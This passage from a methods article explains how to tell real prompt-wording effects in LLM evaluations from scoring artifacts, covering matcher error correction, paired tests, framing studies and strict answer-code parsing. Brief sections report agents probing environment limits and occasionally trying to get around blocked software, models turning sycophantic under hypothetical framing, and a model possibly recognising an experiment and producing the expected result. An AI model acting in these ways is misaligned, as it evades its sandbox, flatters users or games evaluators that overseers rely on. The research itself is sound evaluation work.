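The evaluator must estimate the error rates separately for each variant. If the evaluator pooled the labels from both variants, the rates would be $s=0.825$ and $f=0.125$, and the corrected shares would be 0.66 and 0.54. The false effect would grow from 9 points to 13.

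Fiedler found this kind of failure in real data when comparing two models rather than two prompts (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two LLM judges made many more errors marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting for these errors with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 behind with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave estimates of about 0 and −7 points, but the intervals were roughly 100 points wide.

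They were so wide because the correction divides by $s-f$. An error of one point in $m$ becomes an error of 1.1 points in $q$ when $s-f=0.9$, 2 points when it is 0.5, and 10 points when it is 0.1. For one of Fiedler's judges marking Gemma, $s-f$ was only 0.09. If $s=f$, the matcher reports X equally often whatever the model chose, so the measured rate contains no information about $q$ and the formula divides by zero. The correction can also return impossible values, such as a true share of −10% when the measured rate is 0.15, $f=0.20$ and $s=0.70$. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common when researchers use the correction for disease surveys.

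Izbicki and colleagues also object that the usual correction treats $s$ and $f$ as known, although they too come from a sample. Lee and colleagues' variance formula includes that uncertainty. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)\approx\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n}+q^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n_X}+(1-q)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_{\text{other}}}}{(s-f)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of replies that only the matcher read, and $n_X$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ are the numbers of labelled replies that did and did not choose X. The next table applies it to the example, with 1,000 unlabelled replies per wording besides the 200 labelled ones. The figures are 95% margins in percentage points.

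| Method | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, with $s$ and $f$ treated as exact | ±3 | ±6 | ±7 |
| Correction, with label uncertainty included | ±5 | ±14 | ±14 |
| Hand labels alone | ±7 | ±7 | ±10 |
| Hand labels adjusted by the matcher | ±4 | ±6 | ±7 |

The margin of error for the difference halves if the evaluator treats the error rates as exact, but that precision is false. The third row shows a weakness in the correction. Under wording 2, the matcher is so poor that the evaluator would get a better estimate by ignoring it and using the share of X among the 200 labelled replies.

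The last row uses a method called PPI++, which Fiedler found more reliable in most comparisons. It starts from the share of X in the hand labels, $\bar y$, and adjusts it:

$$\hat q=\bar y+\lambda\,(m_{\text{rest}}-m_{\text{lab}}).$$

Here $m_{\text{lab}}$ and $m_{\text{rest}}$ are the matcher's rates on the labelled and unlabelled replies. If the matcher finds X more often in the unlabelled replies, the labelled sample probably has slightly too few X's by chance, so the estimate moves up. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the matcher gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the hand labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

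The number of labels needed depends on the case. In an example from Lee and colleagues with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. But the measured rate in that example is also 0.3, so the corrected share is zero and the interval loses its negative half. At a measured rate of 0.5, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide with 200 labels split evenly between the two classes.

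### Compare the effect with ordinary variation

A difference that remains after correction may still be due to chance. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on two runs. If the original study ran each prompt only once, measuring this variation requires new runs of the same model version.

Suppose the recorded answer to a question is X with probability $p$ under wording 1 and $p'$ under wording 2. Two runs of wording 1 disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p=0.9$. A flip rate of 18% between wordings might therefore involve no prompt effect at all. One run of each wording disagrees with probability $p(1-p')+p'(1-p)$. Subtracting the average disagreement within the two wordings leaves

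$$p(1-p')+p'(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+p'(1-p')\big]=(p-p')^2.$$

For $p=0.9$ and $p'=0.7$, answers differ 34% of the time between the two wordings and, on average, 30% of the time between runs of the same wording. The difference is $0.2^2$, or 4 percentage points. Subtracting the second rate from the first also removes random misreadings by the matcher, because they inflate both rates. It does not remove misreadings that favour one answer under one wording, because these change $p$ or $p'$.

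The size of this baseline depends on what a study measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, repeated runs accounted for 11% of the variation in the originality of several models' ideas, but 34% of the variation in fluency, a measure of how many ideas a model produces.

Repeated runs can show that rewording a prompt affects a model's answers, but not that the change in meaning is responsible. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When one sentence was paraphrased instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%. Without the second figure, a reader might have attributed the changes to gender bias.

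They then re-examined a study of medical advice that had reported effects of gender and writing style on two Llama models. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text, because larger paraphrases flip more answers. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for emotionally "colorful" language on the smaller model. In a separate comparison with repeated runs, the effect of the edit exceeded sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

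Yang and colleagues had only 100 patient descriptions in that analysis, so they could have missed small gender effects. Their results also don't mean that the sensitivity to paraphrase isn't real. A study of whether wording matters at all needs repeated runs of the same prompt as its baseline, while a claim about a particular feature, such as gender or politeness, needs paraphrases as well.

Once there is a baseline, the comparison should use the same questions under both wordings, because some questions are harder than others and pairing removes that variation. For right-or-wrong marks, the standard choice is McNemar's test. Let $b$ be the number of questions that the model gets right only under wording 1, and $c$ the number it gets right only under wording 2. Questions with the same mark under both wordings carry no information about the difference. If the wording makes no difference, each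 of the other $b+c$ questions is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two models on Yiddish, computes the exact probability from that binomial distribution. For larger counts, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the approximation

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

Suppose a model gets 350 of 500 questions right under wording 1 and 332 under wording 2, with $b=40$ questions right only under wording 1 and $c=22$ right only under wording 2. McNemar's test with a continuity correction gives $\chi^2=17^2/62=4.7$ and a p-value of about 0.03. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.22.

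A scoring artifact can also pass this test, so the marks should come from hand labels or from a matcher that the labels have shown to be accurate under both wordings. The test treats each question as one observation. If there are several runs per question, the evaluator should average the runs for each question and compare the averages, for example by repeatedly resampling whole questions. Resampling the hand labels at the same time includes their uncertainty in the final interval.

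Averaging runs can make much smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison. A paired comparison lowers this to 8 points, and a paired comparison of averaged runs lowers it to 2 to 4. Results from two wordings given to one model may well be even more alike than results from two models, though Wang did not test prompts.

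Studies of prompt sensitivity also make many comparisons. Twelve variants form 66 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about three pairs would look significant even if wording had no effect. Picking out the best and worst variants and testing only those hides the problem. The simplest remedy, Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with that threshold, the next with the threshold for one test fewer, and so on until one is not significant. It is never less powerful than Bonferroni correction. When there are many tests and a few false alarms are tolerable, the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

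### What the patterns mean

A non-significant corrected difference does not prove that the original effect was an artifact, because the interval may be too wide. The evaluator should decide in advance how small a difference would not matter, and call the effect an artifact only if the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 3 points and $q$ near 0.6, an evaluator using only hand labels would need about 2,050 replies per wording if each wording were tested on different questions. If both wordings are tested on the same questions and the true answers differ on 10% of them, about 430 replies per wording are enough.

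| Pattern in the data | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The matcher shows a difference, its error rates differ between variants, and the whole corrected interval is too close to zero to matter | Artifact |
| The difference is about the same in the hand labels and under every scorer, and it exceeds the variation between repeated runs | Real effect |
| Correction shrinks or enlarges the difference, but the corrected interval still excludes zero | Mixture |
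| The matcher shows no difference, but the corrected interval excludes zero | Real effect that the matcher hid |
| People confirm that one variant produces more replies with no answer | Real effect on whether the model answers; its choices may remain undecided |
| The worst-case ranges overlap, and nobody kept the unreadable replies | Undecided |
| The scorers agree, but nobody has labelled replies from each variant | Undecided |
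| The corrected interval includes both zero and differences large enough to matter | Undecided; label more replies |
| The variants differ no more than repeated runs of one prompt do | Undecided; no effect beyond sampling noise |

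## Which prompt effects remain when answers are read reliably?

Some prompt effects are far too large for answer-matching errors to explain. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote in an imaginary life-or-death election, 20 times under each of two wordings. Anyone who votes for A survives, while those who vote for B die if fewer than half of the voters choose B. Wording 1 describes the choice in terms of the voter's own survival, and wording 2 in terms of the group's.

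| | A | B | No usable answer | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 1,472 | 70 | 98 | 4.3% |
| Wording 2 | 346 | 1,128 | 166 | 68.8% |

The gap between the wordings would be smallest if all 98 unusable answers to wording 1 meant B and none of the 166 to wording 2 did. Even then, the share choosing B would be 10.2% under wording 1 and 68.8% under wording 2, a gap of 58.5 points. Closing that gap would also require the matcher to have misread at least 960 of the remaining replies, even though the prompts asked for a single letter. In the five model families where every reply yielded a letter, the share choosing B rose from 4.8% under wording 1 to 71.9% under wording 2.

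Wang and Zhang set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1, so a model's 20 replies to one prompt are probably near copies of each other and amount to a smaller sample than 20 independent replies would. But the share choosing B rose significantly in ten of the 11 model families. In DeepSeek, it rose from 25% to 35%, but not significantly.

### Are the two wordings the same question?

Wang and Zhang call the wordings logically equivalent and support this with a table of who survives in each case, but the table includes outcomes that the prompts don't state. Wording 1 includes the sentence "If you choose option A, you will survive." With wording 2, the reader has to infer this from the fact that only B voters are said to die. Wording 2 states that everyone will survive if more than half choose B, which the reader has to work out from wording 1. In an exact tie, B voters survive under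 wording 1, but wording 2 gives no outcome.

A tie hardly matters in a vote of all humanity. The missing promises matter more, because each prompt spells out the attraction of a different option. Voters also have a strategic reason to answer differently under the two wordings. Everyone survives if all voters choose A or if most choose B, so a voter who cares about other people should consider how those people, who are presumably reading the same text, are likely to vote. If wording 2 makes B look like the obvious choice to most readers, voting A under wording 1 and B under wording 2 is defensible.

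Both wordings also labelled the safe option A and mentioned it first, so letter and position were not balanced. A constant preference for the letter A could not by itself create the difference between the wordings, but it could change the size of that difference by tipping close decisions. Swapping the letters in half the trials would have measured this effect.

If a prompt effect remains after answers are read correctly, the model may be giving a different answer to the same question, it may have become more or less willing to answer, or the new wording may have changed the question enough to make a different answer reasonable.

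### The same rule in different words

Hua and colleagues' human markers had already found that answers to hard science questions changed with the prompt. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) avoids text matching by testing models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In one task, models assigned a priority to a customer-support ticket using a stated three-part rule. Rewording the rule changed accuracy by up to 24 points for Jev, a commercial model, and by 12 to 18 points for three open models built on Qwen3.5.

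Every wording used the same 500 tickets, so sampling error alone would typically spread seven such scores over less than 6 points. But some wordings state the criteria more explicitly than others, so part of the range may reflect extra help. On easier questions, where the text contains an obvious cue, Jev and the two larger Qwen-based models were nearly perfect.

Earlier results showed that option probabilities can be a poor guide to what a chat model would write. This is less of a problem here because these models are built to return probabilities, and software acts on them directly. But we can't infer from the 24-point range how much a chat model's written answers would vary.

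Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an account of why prompts with the same meaning can lead to different outputs. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Let $\mathbf h_0$ and $\mathbf h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts at some layer, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model's next token is $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the rest of the network as a straight line near $\mathbf h_0$, gives

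$$\log\pi(y\mid\mathbf h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid\mathbf h_0)\approx\nabla_{\mathbf h}\log\pi(y\mid\mathbf h_0)^{\top}(\mathbf h_1-\mathbf h_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf h}$ describes how quickly the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

$$\|\nabla_{\mathbf h}\log\pi(y\mid\mathbf h_0)\|\cdot\|\mathbf h_1-\mathbf h_0\|.$$

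If two prompts with the same meaning had nearly the same hidden state, this bound would be close to zero and the outputs would have to be similar. Liu and Chu found that the hidden states of such prompts were far apart in 11 small models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the distance and the gradient still rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly pull pictures of the same class together.

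Even with a large upper bound, the output may not change much. If the hidden states differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the output, the probability stays the same however far apart they are. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1. No two of those vectors can be more than 2 apart, so the figure of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. If the hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them grows even when the angle stays the same.

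Their intervention is better evidence. They ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the other prompt, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, changing the template without the intervention shifted the correct letter's log-probability by 2.49 on average, which means it typically multiplied or divided the probability by about 12. Replacing the state a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model reduced the shift to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73. This shows that differences in the hidden state carry the effect of the wording to the output. That is expected, since copying one run's internal state into another should make the two outputs more alike.

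The experiments also measure only the probability of the next token, which may not match the written answer, and only three of the 12 templates tell the model to reply with a letter. Liu and Chu's account therefore explains how wording can change a model's probabilities, including those used in likelihood scoring, but it doesn't show how often wording changes the final answer.

### Gains and losses

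People tend to take a sure option when outcomes are described as gains and to gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same, using reliable scoring. They told the models to respond with only "A" or "B", randomised the position of the safe option, and got a valid choice in all 11,519 runs they analysed. They also wrote each scenario in both a gain and a loss version, so that a difference between topics could not be mistaken for a framing effect.

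When the models had no further information, all six chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording. GPT-4.1 chose it every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Paraphrasing the scenarios while keeping the gain or loss wording also changed the gap. Across the original scenarios and two paraphrases, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

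Even here, the wordings may not be exactly equivalent. "200 people are saved for certain" leaves out what happens to the other 400, while the loss version states that 400 will die. A reader could reasonably take the first to mean at least 200. In other conditions, the models could open cards with more details, some of which described the outcomes both ways. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in every scenario except the one that mentioned deaths, where they chose it 73% and 66% of the time. Most of the cards also gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so we can't tell whether the models had become less sensitive to wording or were responding to the added arguments for the safe option.

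Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that gain or loss framing had little effect on reasoning models but a large effect on conversational ones. The order of the options also had almost no effect on reasoning models. Each model chose between two gambles ten times per condition, and was told to give the choice alone, or with a one-sentence or brief mathematical justification. Replies without a valid choice did not count towards the rates.

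Their measure of framing differs from Chandramouli and Gernand's in a way that matters. Let $p_x(\text{gain})$ and $p_x(\text{loss})$ be the shares of replies that choose a particular gamble in the two versions of problem $x$. Ge and colleagues define a model's consistency over a set of problems $X$ as

$$1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big|\,p_x(\text{gain})-(1-p_x(\text{loss}))\,\big|.$$

A model gets a perfect score if it chooses a gamble in the gain version exactly as often as it rejects it in the loss version. This scoring makes sense if the loss version turns winnings into losses, since the better gamble then becomes the worse one. But a model that always takes the sure option for gains and always gambles on losses also gets a perfect score, while on Chandramouli and Gernand's measure it would have a framing gap of 100 points. So scores from this formula, at least as printed, do not show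 that reasoning models resist the classic framing effect.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps. In Wang and Zhang's voting study, models with visible reasoning chose B 25% of the time under wording 2, compared with 81% for the rest. Even if all 166 unusable answers belonged to the reasoning group and meant B, that group would have chosen B only 71% of the time. But the two groups probably contain different models, so other differences between them could contribute to the gap.

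In a third study, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found framing effects in reasoning models as well. They asked models for advice on 240 medical, financial, legal and career decisions, giving either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. The advice changed in 33.4% of cases for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ge and colleagues had placed Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that framing barely affects.

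| Task | Models | Reply format | Effect of gain or loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a sure option or a gamble | Six, answering without reasoning | One letter | Safe option 27 to 79 points less popular under loss wording |
| Choose between two gambles | 20, both kinds | Choice, with or without an explanation | Small for reasoning models, large for conversational ones |
| Advise on a risky decision | Seven, including GPT-5 | Structured reply with yes, no or uncertain | Advice changed in 32% of cases |

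The length of the reply doesn't explain the disagreement. Ge and colleagues included replies with only a choice, and a reasoning model can work through the problem before it gives even a one-letter reply. The tasks probably matter more. A model can calculate and compare the expected values of two gambles with stated payoffs, but a decision about surgery or a lawsuit usually has no answer that can be calculated this way. The advice study also let models say "uncertain".

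### Hedging, refusing and recognising the experiment

Nearly all of the effect on advice involves that third option, "uncertain". Across seven models, the recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 cases. It moved to or from "uncertain" in 2,111 of them and switched between yes and no in only 42. Stating the chance of failure instead of the chance of success most often changed the answer from "uncertain" to no (1,301 cases) or from yes to "uncertain" (681 cases). An evaluator who dropped "uncertain" answers as invalid would have found almost no effect.

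Scoring error cannot explain these changes, since more than 99% of the expected replies contained a valid structured answer. Chance explains only part of them. Zhang and colleagues repeated a rephrased version of the test with three of the models, and the advice differed in 34% of comparisons between gain and loss wording but in only 7% between repeats of the same wording. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the advice changed in 6.7% of cases. A 60% chance of success already implies a 40% chance of failure, so stating both should not have mattered. The study is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than the outbreak scenario, where the two versions might mean different things.

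A refusal is a more obvious change in willingness to answer, and a parser can easily hide it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model, to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. When the prompt named the psychology experiment behind the task, the refusal rate rose from 14% to 24% for groups named after painters but fell from 19% to 10% for invented groups assigned by a coin flip. Bose's software first recorded these refusals as parsing failures because it searched for phrases with straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones.

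Refusals also affect comparisons of the remaining answers. If a new wording leads a model to refuse to answer in the cases where it would have favoured one group, the answers it still gives will look fairer even if its preferences have not changed.

Bose's gain-loss experiment shows how a small addition can change what a prompt means. When the prompt didn't mention psychology, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option almost every time under both gain and loss wording, with a difference of 2 points between them. When the model was told the task was a framing experiment, the difference grew to 62 points in the textbook disease scenario and 79 in an invented one. The model may have recognised the experiment and produced the expected result, or it may have taken the name as an instruction. In both cases, naming the experiment adds information to the prompt, so a study that treated the two prompts as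 equivalent would overstate the model's sensitivity to wording. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 points may not mean much.

### A change in rate or a change in kind?

For agents that carry out tasks over many steps, wording can change how often a behaviour occurs without changing what kind of behaviour it is. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave language model agents a folder of public-service records and an open-ended instruction such as "Do what you want." They sorted the runs by the files left behind. Some runs left no files, some left only boilerplate, and others left content that agreed with or contradicted the records.

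To test the effect of wording, they ran two small models with four reworded instructions in four settings, ten times per combination, or 320 runs in total. Llama 3.1 8B wrote only boilerplate files under every wording. Qwen2.5 7B never wrote boilerplate, and its files always agreed with the records. The rates varied much more with wording than the kind of file did. The table shows how often Llama produced something or set itself a task under two sentences that mean the same thing.

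| Wording | Governance | Healthcare | Education | Environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No task has been assigned to you." | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The difference is in the same direction in all four settings and is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise. The evidence for another apparent effect is much weaker. In the governance setting, Llama's rate was 53% under "Do what you want." and 80% to 100% under two rewordings. But when Kozachek and Srivastava reran the original instruction with the same random seeds, the rate was 100%. The model's most common outcome also changed from leaving no file to leaving boilerplate, so something other than the wording caused the shift.

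The kind of file Llama writes therefore seems stable, but a single estimate of how often it writes one is unreliable. There is less evidence for Qwen, which left files in only 12 of its 160 runs.

Wording can also make a behaviour almost disappear. In an earlier test without any records, one model probed the limits of its environment in about three turns per run under the original instructions and in almost none under the rewordings. Across the wider study, most such turns were reasoning about blocked software, and few were attempts to get around the block. Still, an evaluator who used only the reworded instructions would have concluded that this model doesn't probe boundaries.

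Another measure is harder to trust because it depends on phrase matching. Kozachek and Srivastava searched the agent's written reasoning for phrases about needing an instruction. In the education setting, they found such phrases in 60% of Qwen's runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. The rewordings may have changed how often the agent reasoned that it needed an instruction, or only the phrases it used to say so. Reading the reasoning by hand would help settle which.

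A small five-day project in 2026 looked for similar effects in alignment evaluations, which test models for unwanted behaviour such as dishonesty. It applied 26 variations to seven base prompts and tested 14 models for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Language model judges scored the replies. The results were noisy. More capable models were not clearly more consistent, and changes of tone or framing did not reliably have larger effects than typos or formatting changes.

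In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeats of the original prompt. The pattern was weaker in the other two tests. Each variation had only four repeats, so on a yes-or-no measure a single reply could move a prompt's score by 25 percentage points. The project postponed a closer check of the judges, so some of the movement could be scoring error.

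The most consistent effect came from presenting a request as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models drove much of that trend. With so many variations and three tests, one consistent pattern could easily arise by chance. Even if the effect is real, it may be partly a reasonable response to a changed question, since agreeing with someone in a thought experiment is a weaker claim than agreeing with them about the world.

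## Does asking for an exact answer code solve the problem?

Most of the scoring errors described so far arose because a matcher had to interpret a free-text reply. Exact-code parsing avoids this by having the evaluator ask the model to end its reply with a short code, and accept only that code in one fixed place. The "DECISION:" line in the poker study was a simple version of this method.

### How to build it

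The codes should not be ordinary words, or letters that turn up in prose. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, had to allow for Llama 3 8B opening replies with the article "A", as in "A clever question!", where the letter A was also a possible answer. The codes should also differ from each other in every character, so that a single typo cannot turn one into another. Here is a prompt for the loan example:

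```
A customer with a steady income missed one payment last year
and now asks to borrow $5,000. What should the bank do?

VQ7 = approve the loan
KX3 = do not approve the loan
ZJ9 = I can't or won't choose

You may explain your reasoning first. End your reply with one
line in exactly this form, using one of the three codes:
FINAL CODE: <code>
```

Only the first paragraph changes between prompt variants. The format instructions stay identical and in the same place. This Python function reads the reply:

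```python
def read_code(reply, key):
    lines = reply.rstrip().split("\n")
    marked = [x for x in lines if x.startswith("FINAL CODE:")]
    if len(marked) != 1 or lines[-1] != marked[0]:
        return "INVALID"
    code = marked[0].removeprefix("FINAL CODE: ")
    return key.get(code, "INVALID")
```

`key` lists the option each code stands for. The function returns an option only if exactly one line starts with the marker, that line is the last one, and the rest of it exactly matches one of the codes. If any of these conditions fails, the function doesn't try another rule or return a default answer.

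| Earlier text in the reply | Last line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment is a small risk. | FINAL CODE: VQ7 | Approve |
| VQ7 is tempting, but the debt is too high. | FINAL CODE: KX3 | Do not approve |
| (none) | I would not approve the loan. | Invalid |
| (none) | FINAL CODE: VQ7, but for a smaller sum | Invalid |

The third reply is the refusal that partial matching counted as an approval. An evaluator can work out its meaning by hand, but the program should not try to infer it. The program records invalid replies as a separate outcome.

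For each question, the evaluator should randomise which code stands for which option and, separately, the order in which the options are listed, then keep both the same for every wording of that question. The program has to store the key with each reply, because the code can't be matched to an option without it.

It should also log every retry, because retries can hide a prompt effect. Suppose attempts are independent and a model omits the code 30% of the time under one wording. If the program retries up to three times, only $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%, of the questions end up without a code. It is safest to base the main result on first attempts only.

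### What a strict parser cannot fix

A strict parser can still create a prompt effect if one wording makes the model omit the code more often. Suppose the model chooses X 60% of the time under both wordings, but gives a valid code in 98% of replies under the first and 80% under the second. The measured share of X is then 59% under the first wording and 48% under the second, even though the parser never mistook one option for another. The evaluator can at least identify the cause from the number of invalid replies and use that number to put bounds on the effect.

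Omissions can be common when the format is demanding. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open models to reply in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and only 55.7% of the replies were valid. The rate was 65.0% for JSON and 46.5% for Markdown. A single final line should be much easier to produce, but that needs checking for each model.

A model can also give reasons for one option and then output the code for another. Arbitrary codes might make this error more common in small models. One simple test is to ask the model for the code of a named option, such as "approve the loan", and count the errors.

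### Better scoring or an easier question?

Replacing free text with a list of options can change the task's difficulty as well as its scoring. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds and for whom. Each model answered once from memory and once with the relevant rule in the prompt. An answer counted as correct only if every field matched the answer key exactly.

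In an early version of the results, there were 168 cases in which a model was wrong in both conditions. Epstein inspected the questions that produced most of these cases and found that models had often given the right answer in different words. For example, the answer key for one question was "entire_limb", so "the entire limb" was marked wrong. Epstein then added explicit answer options to nine questions and reran every model on them, and the number of such cases on those questions fell from 107 to 16.

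Part of that fall comes from better scoring, since a model choosing from a list can no longer lose marks for a paraphrase. But a model that cannot recall a rule may still recognise it in a list, and it can also guess. The chance of guessing a converted field correctly rose from zero to between 1.3% and 25%.

Random guessing cannot explain the whole fall in failures. A model that knew nothing and had a 25% chance of guessing correctly in each condition would be wrong in both $0.75^2=56\%$ of the time, which would leave about 60 of the 107 failures. Recognition is harder to rule out. On one converted question, the number of models answering correctly from memory rose from 0 to 27 of 28, which fits either explanation. On another, all 28 still failed, so the list did not always reveal the answer.

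Re-scoring the original replies avoids this problem, because the models wrote them without seeing a list. After a simple program standardised capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles, 25 of the 107 failures matched the key. Most of the others were worded differently from the key, and someone would have to read them to find out how many were correct.

Epstein also ran a small test of prompt sensitivity, in which ten models gave consistent answers to between 67% and 93% of 15 reworded questions. Epstein ran it before repairing the keys, so the same scoring flaw could have caused some of the inconsistency.

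### Preferences for a label or a position

Models sometimes favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. On 50 four-option questions, the system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. D was always last, so these counts don't show whether the system favoured the letter or the final position. To correct for this, *PageRecall* asked each question with the option texts in three different orders and took a majority vote. Accuracy on a development set rose from 0.854 to 0.902, but only two answers changed.

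*GYROval* (2026) reviews the research on these preferences and finds that their size is well established but their direction is disputed. It concludes that rearranging the options is the only workable remedy when the evaluator sees nothing but the model's text. Reasoning may also help, since adding "Let's think step by step" greatly reduced position bias in almost all the models tested in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026).

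The effect of randomisation is easy to work out for two options. Suppose a model takes its favourite code in a share $b$ of its replies, whatever that code stands for, and otherwise chooses X with probability $q$. The share of X is then $(1-b)q+b$ when X has the favourite code and $(1-b)q$ when it does not. With each assignment used half the time, the average is

$$(1-b)\,q+\frac{b}{2}.$$

Let $q$ be 0.8 under two wordings, with $b=0$ under wording 1 and $b=0.3$ under wording 2. X gets 80% under wording 1. With a fixed assignment, it gets either 86% or 56% under wording 2, so whether the new wording seems to help or hurt X depends on an arbitrary choice of code. With balanced assignments, X gets 71% under wording 2. The preference still pulls the result towards 50%, but this effect is a real feature of the model's behaviour and no longer depends on which option got which code.

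Worked examples can create a preference as well. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built 1,000 questions from random words and picked the "correct" option at random, so a model should score about 25%. With lettered options and five worked examples, no model averaged below 40%, and some had a median above 95%. When the researchers moved the correct option to a given position, they moved it in the examples too, so a model could score well by copying the pattern. Copying is arguably a sensible response to a meaningless question, but the result is a good reason to vary the correct answers' codes and positions across any examples in the prompt.

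Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the letters with identical dashes and having the model write out its chosen option. A sentence-similarity model then finds the option closest to what it wrote. On real benchmarks, this cut the variance between answer orders to about a third. However, it brings back similarity matching, which risks confusing "approve the loan" with "do not approve the loan". Random codes leave labels in the prompt but do not need similarity matching.

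### Room to refuse or to be unsure

If a prompt allows only two answer codes, the evaluation records a firm choice even when the model would otherwise have given a neutral or conditional answer. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave one of these answers for 48.2% to 100% of stated preferences, depending on the model. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models give substantively different political answers when they must use a four-point scale than when they can write freely.

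The prompt above therefore includes ZJ9. Epstein's answer form also let models decline, and most did so on fewer than 5% of questions, but Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4%. It was correct on 54.7% of all questions and 68.8% of those it answered. A forced choice would have hidden this difference.

However, a model may choose the extra option on questions it could have answered. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to questions where it was never correct. One further-trained version of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, chose it on 86.5% of school science questions, and its accuracy fell by 49 points. The baseline version chose it on 7.1% and lost no accuracy, presumably because it would have got most of those questions wrong anyway.

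One way to check is to ask the same questions again without the extra option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) does this for the items on which a model abstained. The option's position also matters a little. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the abstention rate was 92.6% with "unknown" in the first slot and just over 95% with it in either of the other two.

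The extra option sometimes has little effect. In the social-bias tests in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a neutral option rarely shifted results by more than 5 percentage points. Since the effect is hard to predict, every prompt variant should offer the option in the same words. The evaluator should also count replies that choose it separately from invalid ones, because a model that writes its code, ZJ9, has followed the instructions.

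### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

A required format might also make the answers themselves worse, which a better parser couldn't fix. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Strict formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks but often helped with classification. In a task that required joining the last letters of four names, every GPT-3.5 reply in OpenAI's JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before doing any visible reasoning.

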